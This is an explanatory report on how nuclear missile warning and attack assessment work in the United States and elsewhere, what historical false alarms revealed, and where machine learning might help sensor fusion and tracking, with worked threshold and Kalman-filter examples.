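# AI in Nuclear Early Warning and Attack Assessment, and How Far Human-Control Norms Reach

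## How missile warning works, from detected launch to presidential decision

Nuclear early warning is the detection of a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight. Nuclear-armed states watch for launches with satellites and radars, and military officers turn the data into an attack assessment, which is a judgement of whether an attack is real and what it consists of. The leader who receives that judgement may have only minutes to act on it. Artificial intelligence (AI) software that learns from data can combine sensor reports and sort missiles from other objects, and programs that write text could describe an attack or summarise intelligence about it. Most governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons, however, concern the leader's decision to use the weapons. How far they also cover the analysis behind that decision depends on the order of the steps from detection to decision.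 The United States has published more about these steps than any other nuclear power.

Missile warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and systems that warn leaders, support their decisions and carry their orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) distinguishes NC3, the means, from nuclear command and control, the authority that the president exercises through it. The US system developed piecemeal. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) counts more than 250 components and traces the oldest ideas behind them to 1955, when the United States and Canada planned a line of 57 Arctic radar stations to detect Soviet bombers. By 1957, the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which those radars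 could not detect. The US Air Force completed a set of missile-warning radars in 1961 and began launching infrared warning satellites in the 1970s, and successors to both are still in use.

### The chain, minute by minute

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a public handbook, divides the process into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report events. In correlation, staff and computers combine the reports with intelligence. The warning step tests whether the data are valid, and the assessment step determines how likely it is that an attack is in progress. The chapter doesn't say how long each step takes. The best-known timeline is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019), where Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer and a critic of the system, reconstructed the response to a Russian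 ICBM attack whose first warheads explode 27 to 30 minutes after launch.

The last two columns of the table below show the minutes remaining when each step ends. The submarine figures come from subtracting the time elapsed in the same schedule from the 10 to 15 minutes that *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) gives for the flight of a submarine-launched missile. No public source offers a comparable minute-by-minute account of that case.

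| Minutes after launch | What comes in | Who or what acts | What goes out | Left: ICBM | Left: submarine missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heat of the exhaust plume | Infrared satellites | Detection data to the warning centres | 26–29 | 9–14 |
| 1–4 | Satellite data, intelligence | Warning teams | Confidence that North America is under threat: no, medium or high | 23–26 | 6–11 |
| 4–9 | Medium or high confidence | Commanders and the Pentagon command centre | Notice to the president; a conference call with advisers | 18–21 | 1–6 |
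| 9–10 | Assessment and response options | A senior officer | Briefing of the president | 17–20 | 0–5 |
| 10–15 | Radar echoes | Radars, computers, warning teams | Confirmation; updated impact areas | 12–15 | None |
| 10–17 | Updates and advice | The president | A decision | 10–13 | None |
| 17–20 | The president's choice and identity code | The Pentagon command centre | A launch order | 7–10 | None |
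| 20–27 | The launch order | Missile crews | US missiles leave their silos | 0–3 | None |

The first data come from infrared sensors in orbit, which can detect the hot exhaust plume of a ballistic missile about a minute into its four-to-seven-minute engine burn. The data go at once to several places, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run together; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The plume shows that something has taken off, from where, and roughly in which direction, but not what the missile carries.

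The next step is to separate threats from everything else that is hot or moving. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes how STRATCOM defined this work in a 2011 instruction, which it released in redacted form in 2018 and may since have replaced. Detection means picking an event out of background noise such as aurora and solar glare. Discrimination means identifying the events whose location and heading threaten US interests. Notification means sending the result to command centres. STRATCOM acknowledged in the same passage that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never reduce it to zero. The sorting is constant because most launches are unrelated to an attack on North America. Hayes cites 6 to 20 missiles as normal for a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites, and hundreds in a single day during recent wars.

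How much error the officers tolerate depends on who the warning is for. Troops near a battlefield have very little time to take cover, so US commanders chose speed and accepted more false reports. For an attack on North America, they demand warning that is "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Hayes doubts that unambiguous warning is realistic, since information in a crisis is normally degraded. The battlefield and North American warning services also share satellites and a ground processing site, so a fault in these shared systems can affect both.

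By the fourth minute, after about three minutes with the data, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. Their answer is a professional judgement. The US Department of Defense says it is based on sensor information and the NORAD commander's view of whether that information is valid, and that staff call the sensor sites to confirm the automated displays. The NORAD commander assesses only attacks on North America. STRATCOM assesses attacks on US spacecraft, and takes over the assessment of missile attacks elsewhere if the responsible regional command cannot make it.

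On Blair's schedule, the president is not told if the answer is "no". If confidence is medium or high, the president and any advisers the staff can reach join a conference call. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026, a different author from Hayes) describes calls that widen in stages, from first sessions that assess the warning data, to a missile attack conference once the signs of a launch are stronger, and finally to a conference that oversees the sending of orders. Hayes, using a naval thesis from 1985, reports that routine missile display conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the 1980s and that conferences to evaluate a possible threat quadrupled, but only six events led to the next stage, a threat assessment conference.

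The briefing lasts about a minute and covers the threat, the response options, their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia) and a recommendation. In Blair's 2019 account, the STRATCOM commander delivers it. In the account he published three months later, the duty officer at the Pentagon delivers it and STRATCOM adds detail about the forces. The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part if they get on the line in time. Blair notes that they sometimes fail to, both in exercises and in real events. They speak only if the president asks for their views.

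Ground radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain, Massachusetts and California provide the next data, but they cannot detect an ICBM until it rises above their horizon, usually after its engines have stopped. Computers combine successive radar echoes into a track, the estimated path of one object, and extend it to predict where and when the object will land. These tracks supply much of the attack characterization, the part of the assessment that describes the attack's origin, size, weapon types, likely targets and impact times. Because radar detects ICBMs late, the president receives this fuller description after the first briefing, while already deliberating.

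Blair estimates that this deliberation could last up to seven minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two to three minutes at best, once officers have ruled out a false alarm and reserved enough time to fire. Both are outside estimates, and the gap between them shows how much the figure depends on assumptions about the earlier steps.

Missiles launched from submarines leave too little time for the schedule. Their flight lasts 10 to 15 minutes, so a briefing that began at minute nine might end as the first warhead arrived, and the officers would have to compress or skip steps. Coastal radars could help, since they may pick up a missile from nearby waters earlier in its flight than Arctic radars pick up one from central Russia. But coverage is uneven. Hays points out that the United States has shut two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia. Cruise missiles launched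 from submarines close to the coast might arrive without warning.

### Two kinds of sensor

Infrared satellites and radars tend to fail for different reasons. Solar glare can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor but returns no radar echo. An object in orbit can look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect. Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, so that a single error of this sort cannot be mistaken for an attack. A second infrared satellite does not provide this check, because the same natural effect could cause false alarms in both. Two satellites that view one plume from different angles do locate it better, and STRATCOM's 2011 instruction required such stereo coverage before regional warning could be rated fully operational.

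Published accounts differ on when a second sensor has to confirm the detection. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. On Blair's schedule, the president has already been briefed by the time the radars report. Hays also allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. The Pentagon writes that two sources "help clarify the operational situation", which does not amount to requiring confirmation from both before anyone acts. For an ICBM, Blair's order is more plausible, because waiting for radar would use up a third to a half of the flight. If so, dual phenomenology protects the final assessment better than the first call, and an error in handling infrared data could reach the president some minutes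 before any radar could correct it.

### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. Countries that plan for it fear that if they wait, they may lose their missile silos and most of their command posts, which sit at fixed places an enemy can target. Blair dates the American procedure to the 1960s, when planners designed a protocol to fit warning, assessment, decision and execution into the 15 to 30 minutes between the launch of Soviet missiles and their arrival.

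The United States deliberately leaves it uncertain whether it would do this. According to Hays, its plans contain elements of launching on confirmed warning, launching after the first detonations, and riding out the whole attack before replying. Hays uses "launch under attack" for a response after the first detonations, but Lewis uses it for firing before any warhead has landed, which this report calls launch on warning.

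Specialists have disagreed for decades about the merits of this option. The National Security Archive (2019) records that the science adviser Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official in the Reagan administration, denounced it in the *Washington Post*. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) favour keeping the ability to fire quickly. They argue that it complicates an enemy's planning and that a president can always decline to use it. They accept that very short decision windows raise the risk of miscalculation, and they recommend making forces and communications harder to destroy to reduce the need for haste.

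Blair disagrees with Chambers and colleagues partly because they call the US nuclear posture highly survivable. He grants that submarines can last for months at sea, but expects the network that would send them orders to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. That weakness creates the pressure to launch early, but Blair considers launch on warning infeasible and unsafe, given the limits of the warning system. He would prefer to abandon launch on warning and build a command network that can endure an attack.

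On either view, the option to launch on warning makes more depend on the assessment. A president who waits for the first explosions can also draw on US satellite sensors that detect nuclear detonations. One who launches on warning acts without that evidence, and crews cannot recall or disable an ICBM once it has left its silo. Only the officers' judgement, formed from plumes and radar tracks, can then prevent a sensor fault from leading to a nuclear strike. A false positive, the report of an attack that is not happening, could start a war, while a false negative, the failure to report a real one, could lead to the loss of the country's silos and perhaps its leadership. Shanahan notes that in other scenarios leaders might deliberate for days or weeks.

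### Warning, assessment, decision and execution

Four steps in the chain need separate names because promises about human control apply to different steps. Tactical warning is notice from sensors that an attack has been launched or is under way. Attack assessment is the judgement officers make from that notice. The employment decision is the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons, or to stop using them. Execution is everything done to carry out that decision, from formatting the order in the Pentagon to turning the keys in a launch centre.

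US law and practice reserve for the president only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The officers who state their confidence at minute four do not make that decision, but they largely determine whether the president faces it and what the president understands to be happening. A promise that a human will always decide on nuclear use would hold even if software had produced the entire briefing. Some official statements also cover actions that inform the decision, which makes it harder to tell exactly what they cover.

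### What computers already do

Automation in warning predates the satellites. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, connected North American air-defence centres that directed interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Today, as Saltini and colleagues describe the US system, software gathers raw sensor feeds, classifies initial alerts and escalates them when the data cross preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic path. It calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, impact point and time to target, and compares tracks with intelligence databases to help judge whether an alarm is real. Later in the process, programs present response options and compose the emergency messages that carry an order. Analysts verify the outputs, but they have so little time that the software does much of the calculation.

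These programs mostly follow rules that people wrote in advance. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists, classes such rule-based software as "classic AI" and reports that the United States already uses it for sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one picture of objects and events. A machine-learning program instead derives its behaviour from patterns in example data, so nobody writes down the rules it applies. A language model is a machine-learning system, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text in answer to a prompt. According to the workshop summary, the US government is probably exploring machine learning for NC3, but whether it uses text-generating systems there is unknown.

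Published claims conflict partly because experts count different things as AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged that the integration of cutting-edge AI was very likely under way. They inferred this from official statements and laboratory partnerships because the details are secret. If threshold alarms and trajectory software count as AI, then AI arrived decades ago.

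Such software can have a human in the loop, meaning that a step cannot be completed unless a person acts, or a human on the loop, meaning that the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The regional warning service that reports missiles to US troops abroad had a human in the loop under STRATCOM's 2011 instruction. In peacetime, an operator had to take two separate actions, such as entering the release command twice, before a missile report went out. In a crisis, the site commander could reduce this to one. If the software had sent its reports automatically and the operator could only cancel them, the operator would have been on the loop. Neither term depends on how much the person understands about the data or how long they have to examine it, so an operator who presses a button twice in two seconds is still in the loop.

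### Russia and China

Far less is public about other countries' systems. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, based on a workshop covering ten national systems, warns that most researchers work from outside and that secrecy limits what they can claim. It is well documented that Russia, like the United States, has both infrared warning satellites and large ground radars, and that a Soviet satellite system raised a false alarm in 1983. Russia's published doctrine also lists reliable data about a ballistic missile launch against it among the conditions for nuclear use, so launch on warning is at least an option. Outsiders can only infer how Russian officers weigh a satellite report that radar has not confirmed, and how sure they must be before they call the president. Even less is public about China. Saltini and colleagues describe a simpler NC3 system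 with little Cold War hardware to refit, which makes it easier to install new technology quickly. Vladimir Putin said publicly in October 2019 that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launching on warning, but this is an American interpretation of Chinese satellites, radars and exercises. Beijing has published no account of who would assess an attack or how.

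## Past false alarms and what exposed them

Missile warning systems produce false indications every day, and officers dismiss nearly all of them at the first stage. The best published counts are American and date from 1980, when US senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a run of alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Each time, a sensor had picked up something real, such as heat resembling a missile's, or staff had moved or adjusted a sensor. Officers held another 78 conferences in 1979, and 69 in the first half of 1980, because a detection might have threatened North America. Only four events in the two years led to a threat assessment conference, and no alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference, the stage that brings in the president.

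The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, gave a slightly different total. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five threat assessment conferences, the fifth on 6 June 1980. Including the fifth is probably a mistake, because a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the alarm before it reached a threat assessment conference.

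Older figures are harder to compare because officials counted only serious cases as false alarms. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski told President Jimmy Carter that there had been seven since 1960, and that NORAD had stated "no" confidence in an attack each time. Another false alarm followed three months later. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, traced it to a computer error in a radar system. He had thought an attack unlikely from the start because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence.

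Real objects in the sky triggered two of the four conferences in 1979 and 1980. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the Oregon coast detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and identified it as a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described joining the conference call at 4 a.m. and learning that the radar indicated a launch "with high confidence", with impact 150 nautical miles offshore. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

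On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands for troop training. Early tracking could not rule out North America as the target of one of them, which led to a threat assessment conference. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, noted that the missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Faults in NORAD's own computer system, rather than real launches, caused the other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980.

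### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and staff could not immediately tell that the data were false. As designed, the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979).

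Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran US bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon command centre both received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within 60 seconds, their officers had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies at about the same time. The infrared satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, and less than six minutes after the first alarm its members had judged the alarm false.

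The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer sequence, with three minutes of test data and eight minutes until NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. A headline from a later National Security Archive collection, which puts the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400, says NORAD concluded at minute eight that an attack was under way. The headline conflicts with both other accounts and is probably missing the word "no".

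Sources also disagree about how far the military response went. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Kimball (2019) also reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown had reason to reassure the president, but his memo was secret, specific and written soon after the event, so it is the better evidence. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records that ten fighters did take off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would run a nuclear war, though the president was not on board.

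Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The Archive disputes this, saying that NORAD was testing software for its new computer system, 427M, and that the simulated attack reached the live display in a way nobody could explain. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of government documents, includes a note by Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, saying that it was "not possible to figure out what happened". Carter wrote on Brown's memo that the mistake "should have been reported to me immediately".

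NORAD could remove the opportunity for the error without knowing the exact cause. It first banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. It then built a separate $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs so that programmers no longer had to test software on the machines used to detect an attack.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

The alarms of the following summer began after the computers had analysed the sensor data. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. Each had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent circuit began replacing some of those zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each recipient.

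NORAD's screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles. Its staff also had no display of what they were sending to others. Officers at SAC's headquarters in Nebraska therefore saw an attack that did not appear on the screens in Colorado, where the warning was supposed to originate. The timings below for 3 June come mainly from Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), with details from Hart and Goldwater.

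| Minutes after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (2:26 a.m. in Washington) | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, soon 200 | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| Under 2 | SAC: display then cleared | Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started engines, then shut them down and stayed aboard |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | The command posts looked for the source |
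| 12 | Pentagon: 200 missiles | The duty officer called a missile display conference |
| After 12 | Pentagon: 220 land-based missiles, all shown as having landed | The duty officer called a threat assessment conference; NORAD stated that there was no attack |
| 32–33 | No confirmed threat | The conference ended, then SAC's alert |

Officers at every post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not develop as an attack would, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon's duty officer still called the threat assessment conference, partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. Calling it set off standard precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. The National Security Archive describes the reasons for that takeoff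 as mysterious, but Brown and the senators attribute it to the conference procedure.

The same fault had occurred on 28 May, but it lasted only six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act on. After 3 June, NORAD installed a program to catch a repeat and kept its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On the afternoon of 6 June the fault came back and the new program failed to stop it. SAC's screens showed 2,000 missiles, and its crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately declared that it had no confidence in the data, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

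Investigators had some trouble proving that the chip was to blame. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again. Four sets of tests ruled out tarnish on its pins, and a contractor finally concluded that the chip had caused the alarms. The more important weakness was in the design, which used a blank attack warning as a routine line check and did not adequately test whether the message leaving the building matched the one NORAD's computers had composed.

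The repairs addressed that weakness. NORAD replaced the line check with a message that contained no missile counts, added error-detecting codes, and gave its staff a screen showing what they were transmitting. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every outgoing warning, which put a human in the loop at that step. SAC's duty officers had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Now, under most conditions, they had to compare NORAD's data with data sent directly from the sensors. A command history published by the National Security Archive records a similar order in June from the Joint Chiefs, who told commanders not to raise the readiness of their forces on computer-generated warnings until direct sensor data had confirmed them.

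The inquiries disagreed about how serious the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly recognised the machines' errors. GAO thought the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose argument the Archive summarises, criticises officials for habitually blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the organisation that let one fault spread so far. He also notes that officers might have reacted differently if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Kuril Islands launches came only eleven weeks before the chip failed.

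They also disagreed about the remedy. The senators said slow purchasing rules had left the equipment outdated, and they wanted warning computers exempted from those rules. GAO found no link between the rules and the false alarms, which it blamed on faulty procedures and software. It attributed the long delays in the 427M system to divided management and an order to use standard military computers that did not suit NORAD's work. Odom doubted that the armed forces should be investigating themselves at all, and in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980) he urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission.

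### The night call to Brzezinski

One of these alarms supposedly brought Brzezinski within a minute of waking President Carter. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later became defence secretary, told the story in a 1996 memoir. Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to ring Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates blamed an exercise tape, so the National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980.

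The June date fits the records better. That alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted about half an hour, long enough for three calls, whereas officers dismissed the November alarm in less than six minutes. The figure of 2,200 also contains only the two digits the faulty chip could have produced. The Archive's later collection quotes Odom on the June conference: "I monitored the call last night". UPI (2019) puts the November alarm at 3 a.m. as well, but some histories place it in mid-morning Washington time, which would rule out a night call. The exercise tape and the figure of 250 do not fit June, so Gates may have merged two incidents.

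### Sunlight read as missiles, September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm came from the sensor itself. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an infrared satellite signalled a missile launch from a US field, then four more within minutes. Computers at the satellite control centre south of Moscow gave the warning their highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell headquarters whether it was genuine.

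Soviet designers had tried to prevent this kind of error. According to Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, their satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising plume would appear against dark space instead of the bright Earth. That night, close to the autumn equinox, the satellite, the sun and a bank of high cloud lined up so that reflected sunlight reached the sensor from the direction of the missile fields. The computers mistook this real infrared signal for a missile plume.

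Petrov reported a false alarm by telephone. In interviews years later, he gave several reasons. He thought the United States would not begin a war with five missiles. He distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only the year before, and operators watching its optical picture saw no plumes. Radar had not confirmed the launches, but it could not have done so at that distance for several more minutes, so the lack of a radar report was not yet evidence of a false alarm. Petrov put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. His judgment was confirmed only as time passed and the radars still detected nothing.

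Petrov had no authority to launch Soviet missiles, though popular accounts often describe him as refusing to do so. He assessed possible attacks at a single site and reported to his superiors in the warning forces, who ranked below the general staff and the political leadership. It is unclear from published accounts how much of the satellite data went up the chain automatically alongside his call.

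It is also uncertain what Soviet leaders would have required before acting. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither Russia nor the United States would consider using nuclear weapons on the evidence of one system, and that satellites, radars and other intelligence would have to agree. This was an official response to publicity about Petrov, so it deserves some caution, but Podvig has also argued that a satellite alarm alone was unlikely to lead to a launch. If this is right, a mistaken report from Petrov would have alarmed Soviet leaders and left them less time to deliberate, but a launch would still have required the agreement of several more people and confirmation from at least one other kind of sensor.

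Any mistake was more dangerous in 1983. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret 1990 review by a US presidential advisory board. The board found that Soviet leaders had really come to believe Washington might be seeking the ability to strike first, and concluded that relations in 1983 may have been on "a hair trigger".

Soviet investigators traced the reflections. The warning forces later added satellites in a different orbit, which gave them a second angle on the same launch fields. Petrov received a reprimand for not keeping the log up to date during the alarm.

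People who want to keep humans in nuclear warning often cite Petrov, and his case supports them up to a point. He drew on information the computer lacked, about how wars start and how new the satellites were. But most of what we know about his reasoning comes from what he said long after the event. By his own account, he was an engineer among officers with more conventional military training, and another person on shift might have passed the warning on. His strongest argument would also have misled him if the United States had opened an attack with a handful of missiles aimed at Soviet leaders.

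### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway's Arctic coast to study the northern lights. It was bigger than earlier ones, and to a Russian radar its early path resembled that of a missile from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks before, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal that connects a Russian president to the general staff, for the first time. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Specialists still dispute how seriously Russian commanders took the alarm. The radar had worked well, but its crews lacked the launch notice they needed to identify the rocket. Russia and the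 United States later agreed to exchange launch notices more systematically, though their planned joint warning centre in Moscow never opened.

### What a learned classifier might have done

None of these systems used machine learning, so any claim about how it would have performed is inference. Its performance would have depended mostly on where the fault entered the system.

In November 1979, NORAD's displays worked, but the input was a test scenario, which engineers write to resemble a real attack as closely as they can. A classifier that saw only those data would probably have labeled them an attack with high confidence. Its training examples of a mass missile attack would themselves have been simulations, because no such attack has ever happened. A mismatch between NORAD's display and the satellite and radar data exposed the error. Software can check for such a mismatch with a simple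 rule, without machine learning. Software that merged every source into one picture might even have hidden the mismatch, unless it also showed officers the separate feeds.

In June 1980, the chip corrupted the warning messages after the sensor data had been analyzed, so a classifier used in that analysis would not have helped. A program trained to spot unusual traffic might have flagged attack figures containing only 2s and 0s. The error-detecting codes that NORAD installed do the same job with fewer resources, and engineers can prove which errors they detect.

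The 1983 false alarm is the best case for machine learning. Given enough labelled examples of sunlight on cloud, a classifier might well have learned to tell a steady reflection from a plume that brightens, moves and burns out. But the satellites were new and the alignment was rare, so training data from their first year might not have included it. The model would then have repeated the mistake, perhaps with a confidence score as high as the rating on Petrov's screen. The Oregon radar made a similar error in 1979, also with high confidence. A classifier could have compared the Norwegian rocket's track with those of known research rockets, but this one was larger than its predecessors, and advance notice of the launch, had it been delivered, would have made that comparison unnecessary.

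In every case, evidence from outside the faulty component exposed the error. It came from a sensor feed that bypassed NORAD, a telephone call to Colorado, a radar that found nothing, or a few more minutes of flight. The independence of that evidence mattered more than how sophisticated any single component was.

### The alarms nobody has published

The known cases are a poor sample because they include only alarms that someone caught and someone later disclosed. The American alarm of November 1979 became public because it leaked within days, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained about it to Carter. Odom dismissed the complaint as propaganda in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*. The alarm of 28 May 1980 stayed out of public view for three decades, and the one Petrov handled stayed out of view for most of a decade. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that their equipment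 sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of it before June 1980. In 1985, after the repairs, GAO told Congress that false events had not stopped and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands still did not process data identically.

The same records don't show whether officers would mistake a real attack for a false alarm, because no such attack has occurred. Hart and Goldwater asked whether controllers who were so good at recognising stray data could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after it. Brown had the same worry, and promised Carter that repeated false alarms would not lead officers to ignore a real one. There is no public record of Chinese false alarms.

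## Machine learning for combining sensor data and classifying tracks

Software has to reduce a large volume of sensor readings to a short list of objects before officers can judge whether an attack is real. It finds hot spots in infrared images, links those that belong to one object, estimates the object's path, merges that path with radar data and classifies the object. Engineers developed conventional methods for these tasks during the Cold War. Machine learning improves on some of these methods much more than on others, and the US Space Force has begun to use it in the ground systems that process missile-warning data.

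### Finding a hot spot

A distant missile appears in an infrared satellite's images as a bright dot no more than a few pixels wide. Conventional software compares each pixel with its surroundings and flags any that are much brighter. Suppose the background averages 100 units of brightness, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 5, and the software flags anything above 125. If the variation follows a bell curve, noise alone will exceed that threshold about once in 3.5 million readings. A sensor that takes a million readings a second would produce about 17 false detections a minute. Lowering the threshold to 120 would let the software detect dimmer missiles but raise false detections to about 1,900 a minute.

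Real backgrounds do not fit a bell curve neatly. Sunlit cloud edges, gas flares and wildfires can be as bright as a missile and stay bright for longer. A detector trained on images with marked targets can learn to use the shape and texture of the surroundings. In *Dense Nested Attention Network for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2023), Boyang Li, Chao Xiao and colleagues tested such a detector on 1,327 small images with simulated targets on infrared backgrounds. It found nearly 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly marked about four pixels in a million, or roughly one pixel in every four images. A conventional background filter found fewer than 80 per cent of the targets and wrongly marked far more pixels.

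Those rates don't apply to missile warning, where a satellite continuously watches a large part of the Earth and the targets are real. The simple threshold also still has the advantage that engineers who know how the background varies can calculate its false-alarm rate in advance, whereas they have to test a learned detector to measure its rate.

### Linking detections and estimating a path

Random noise rarely looks like a moving object for long, so software predicts where each object should appear next and searches a small area around that point, called a gate. The software adds a detection inside the gate to the object's track, and may start a new track from a detection outside every gate.

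A tracking program's gates, the regions where it expects each object's next detection, overlap when missiles leave neighbouring silos together. Three detections can be matched to three objects in six ways, and ten to ten in more than 3.6 million. Conventional tracking programs keep the most likely combinations and discard the rest as new data arrive. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a September 2026 call for software from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, lists closely spaced objects among the things existing tools handle badly. A learned model can score possible matches on brightness and motion together, which may help when tracks cross.

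The standard way to estimate a path is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It predicts where the object should be, then corrects the prediction with the next measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. For example, if the filter places an object 500 km along its path, moving at 6 km a second, it predicts 506 km one second later. The variance of its position estimate (the square of the standard deviation) grows from 3 to 4 in that second because the object may have changed speed. The radar then reports 509 km, with a variance of 1. The filter therefore gives the radar report four times as much weight as the prediction, and its new estimate is 508.4 km.

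- Prediction: 500 + 6 × 1 = 506 km
- Weight given to the radar: 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8
- Updated position: 506 + 0.8 × (509 − 506) = 508.4 km
- Updated variance: (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new estimate is closer to the radar's figure because the prediction was less certain. The same numbers are used to set the gate. The typical gap between prediction and report is the square root of 4 + 1, or about 2.2 km, so a report 3 km from the prediction is unremarkable, while one 20 km away probably comes from something else. A full filter tracks position and speed in three dimensions, and would also use this report to raise its estimate of the object's speed slightly.

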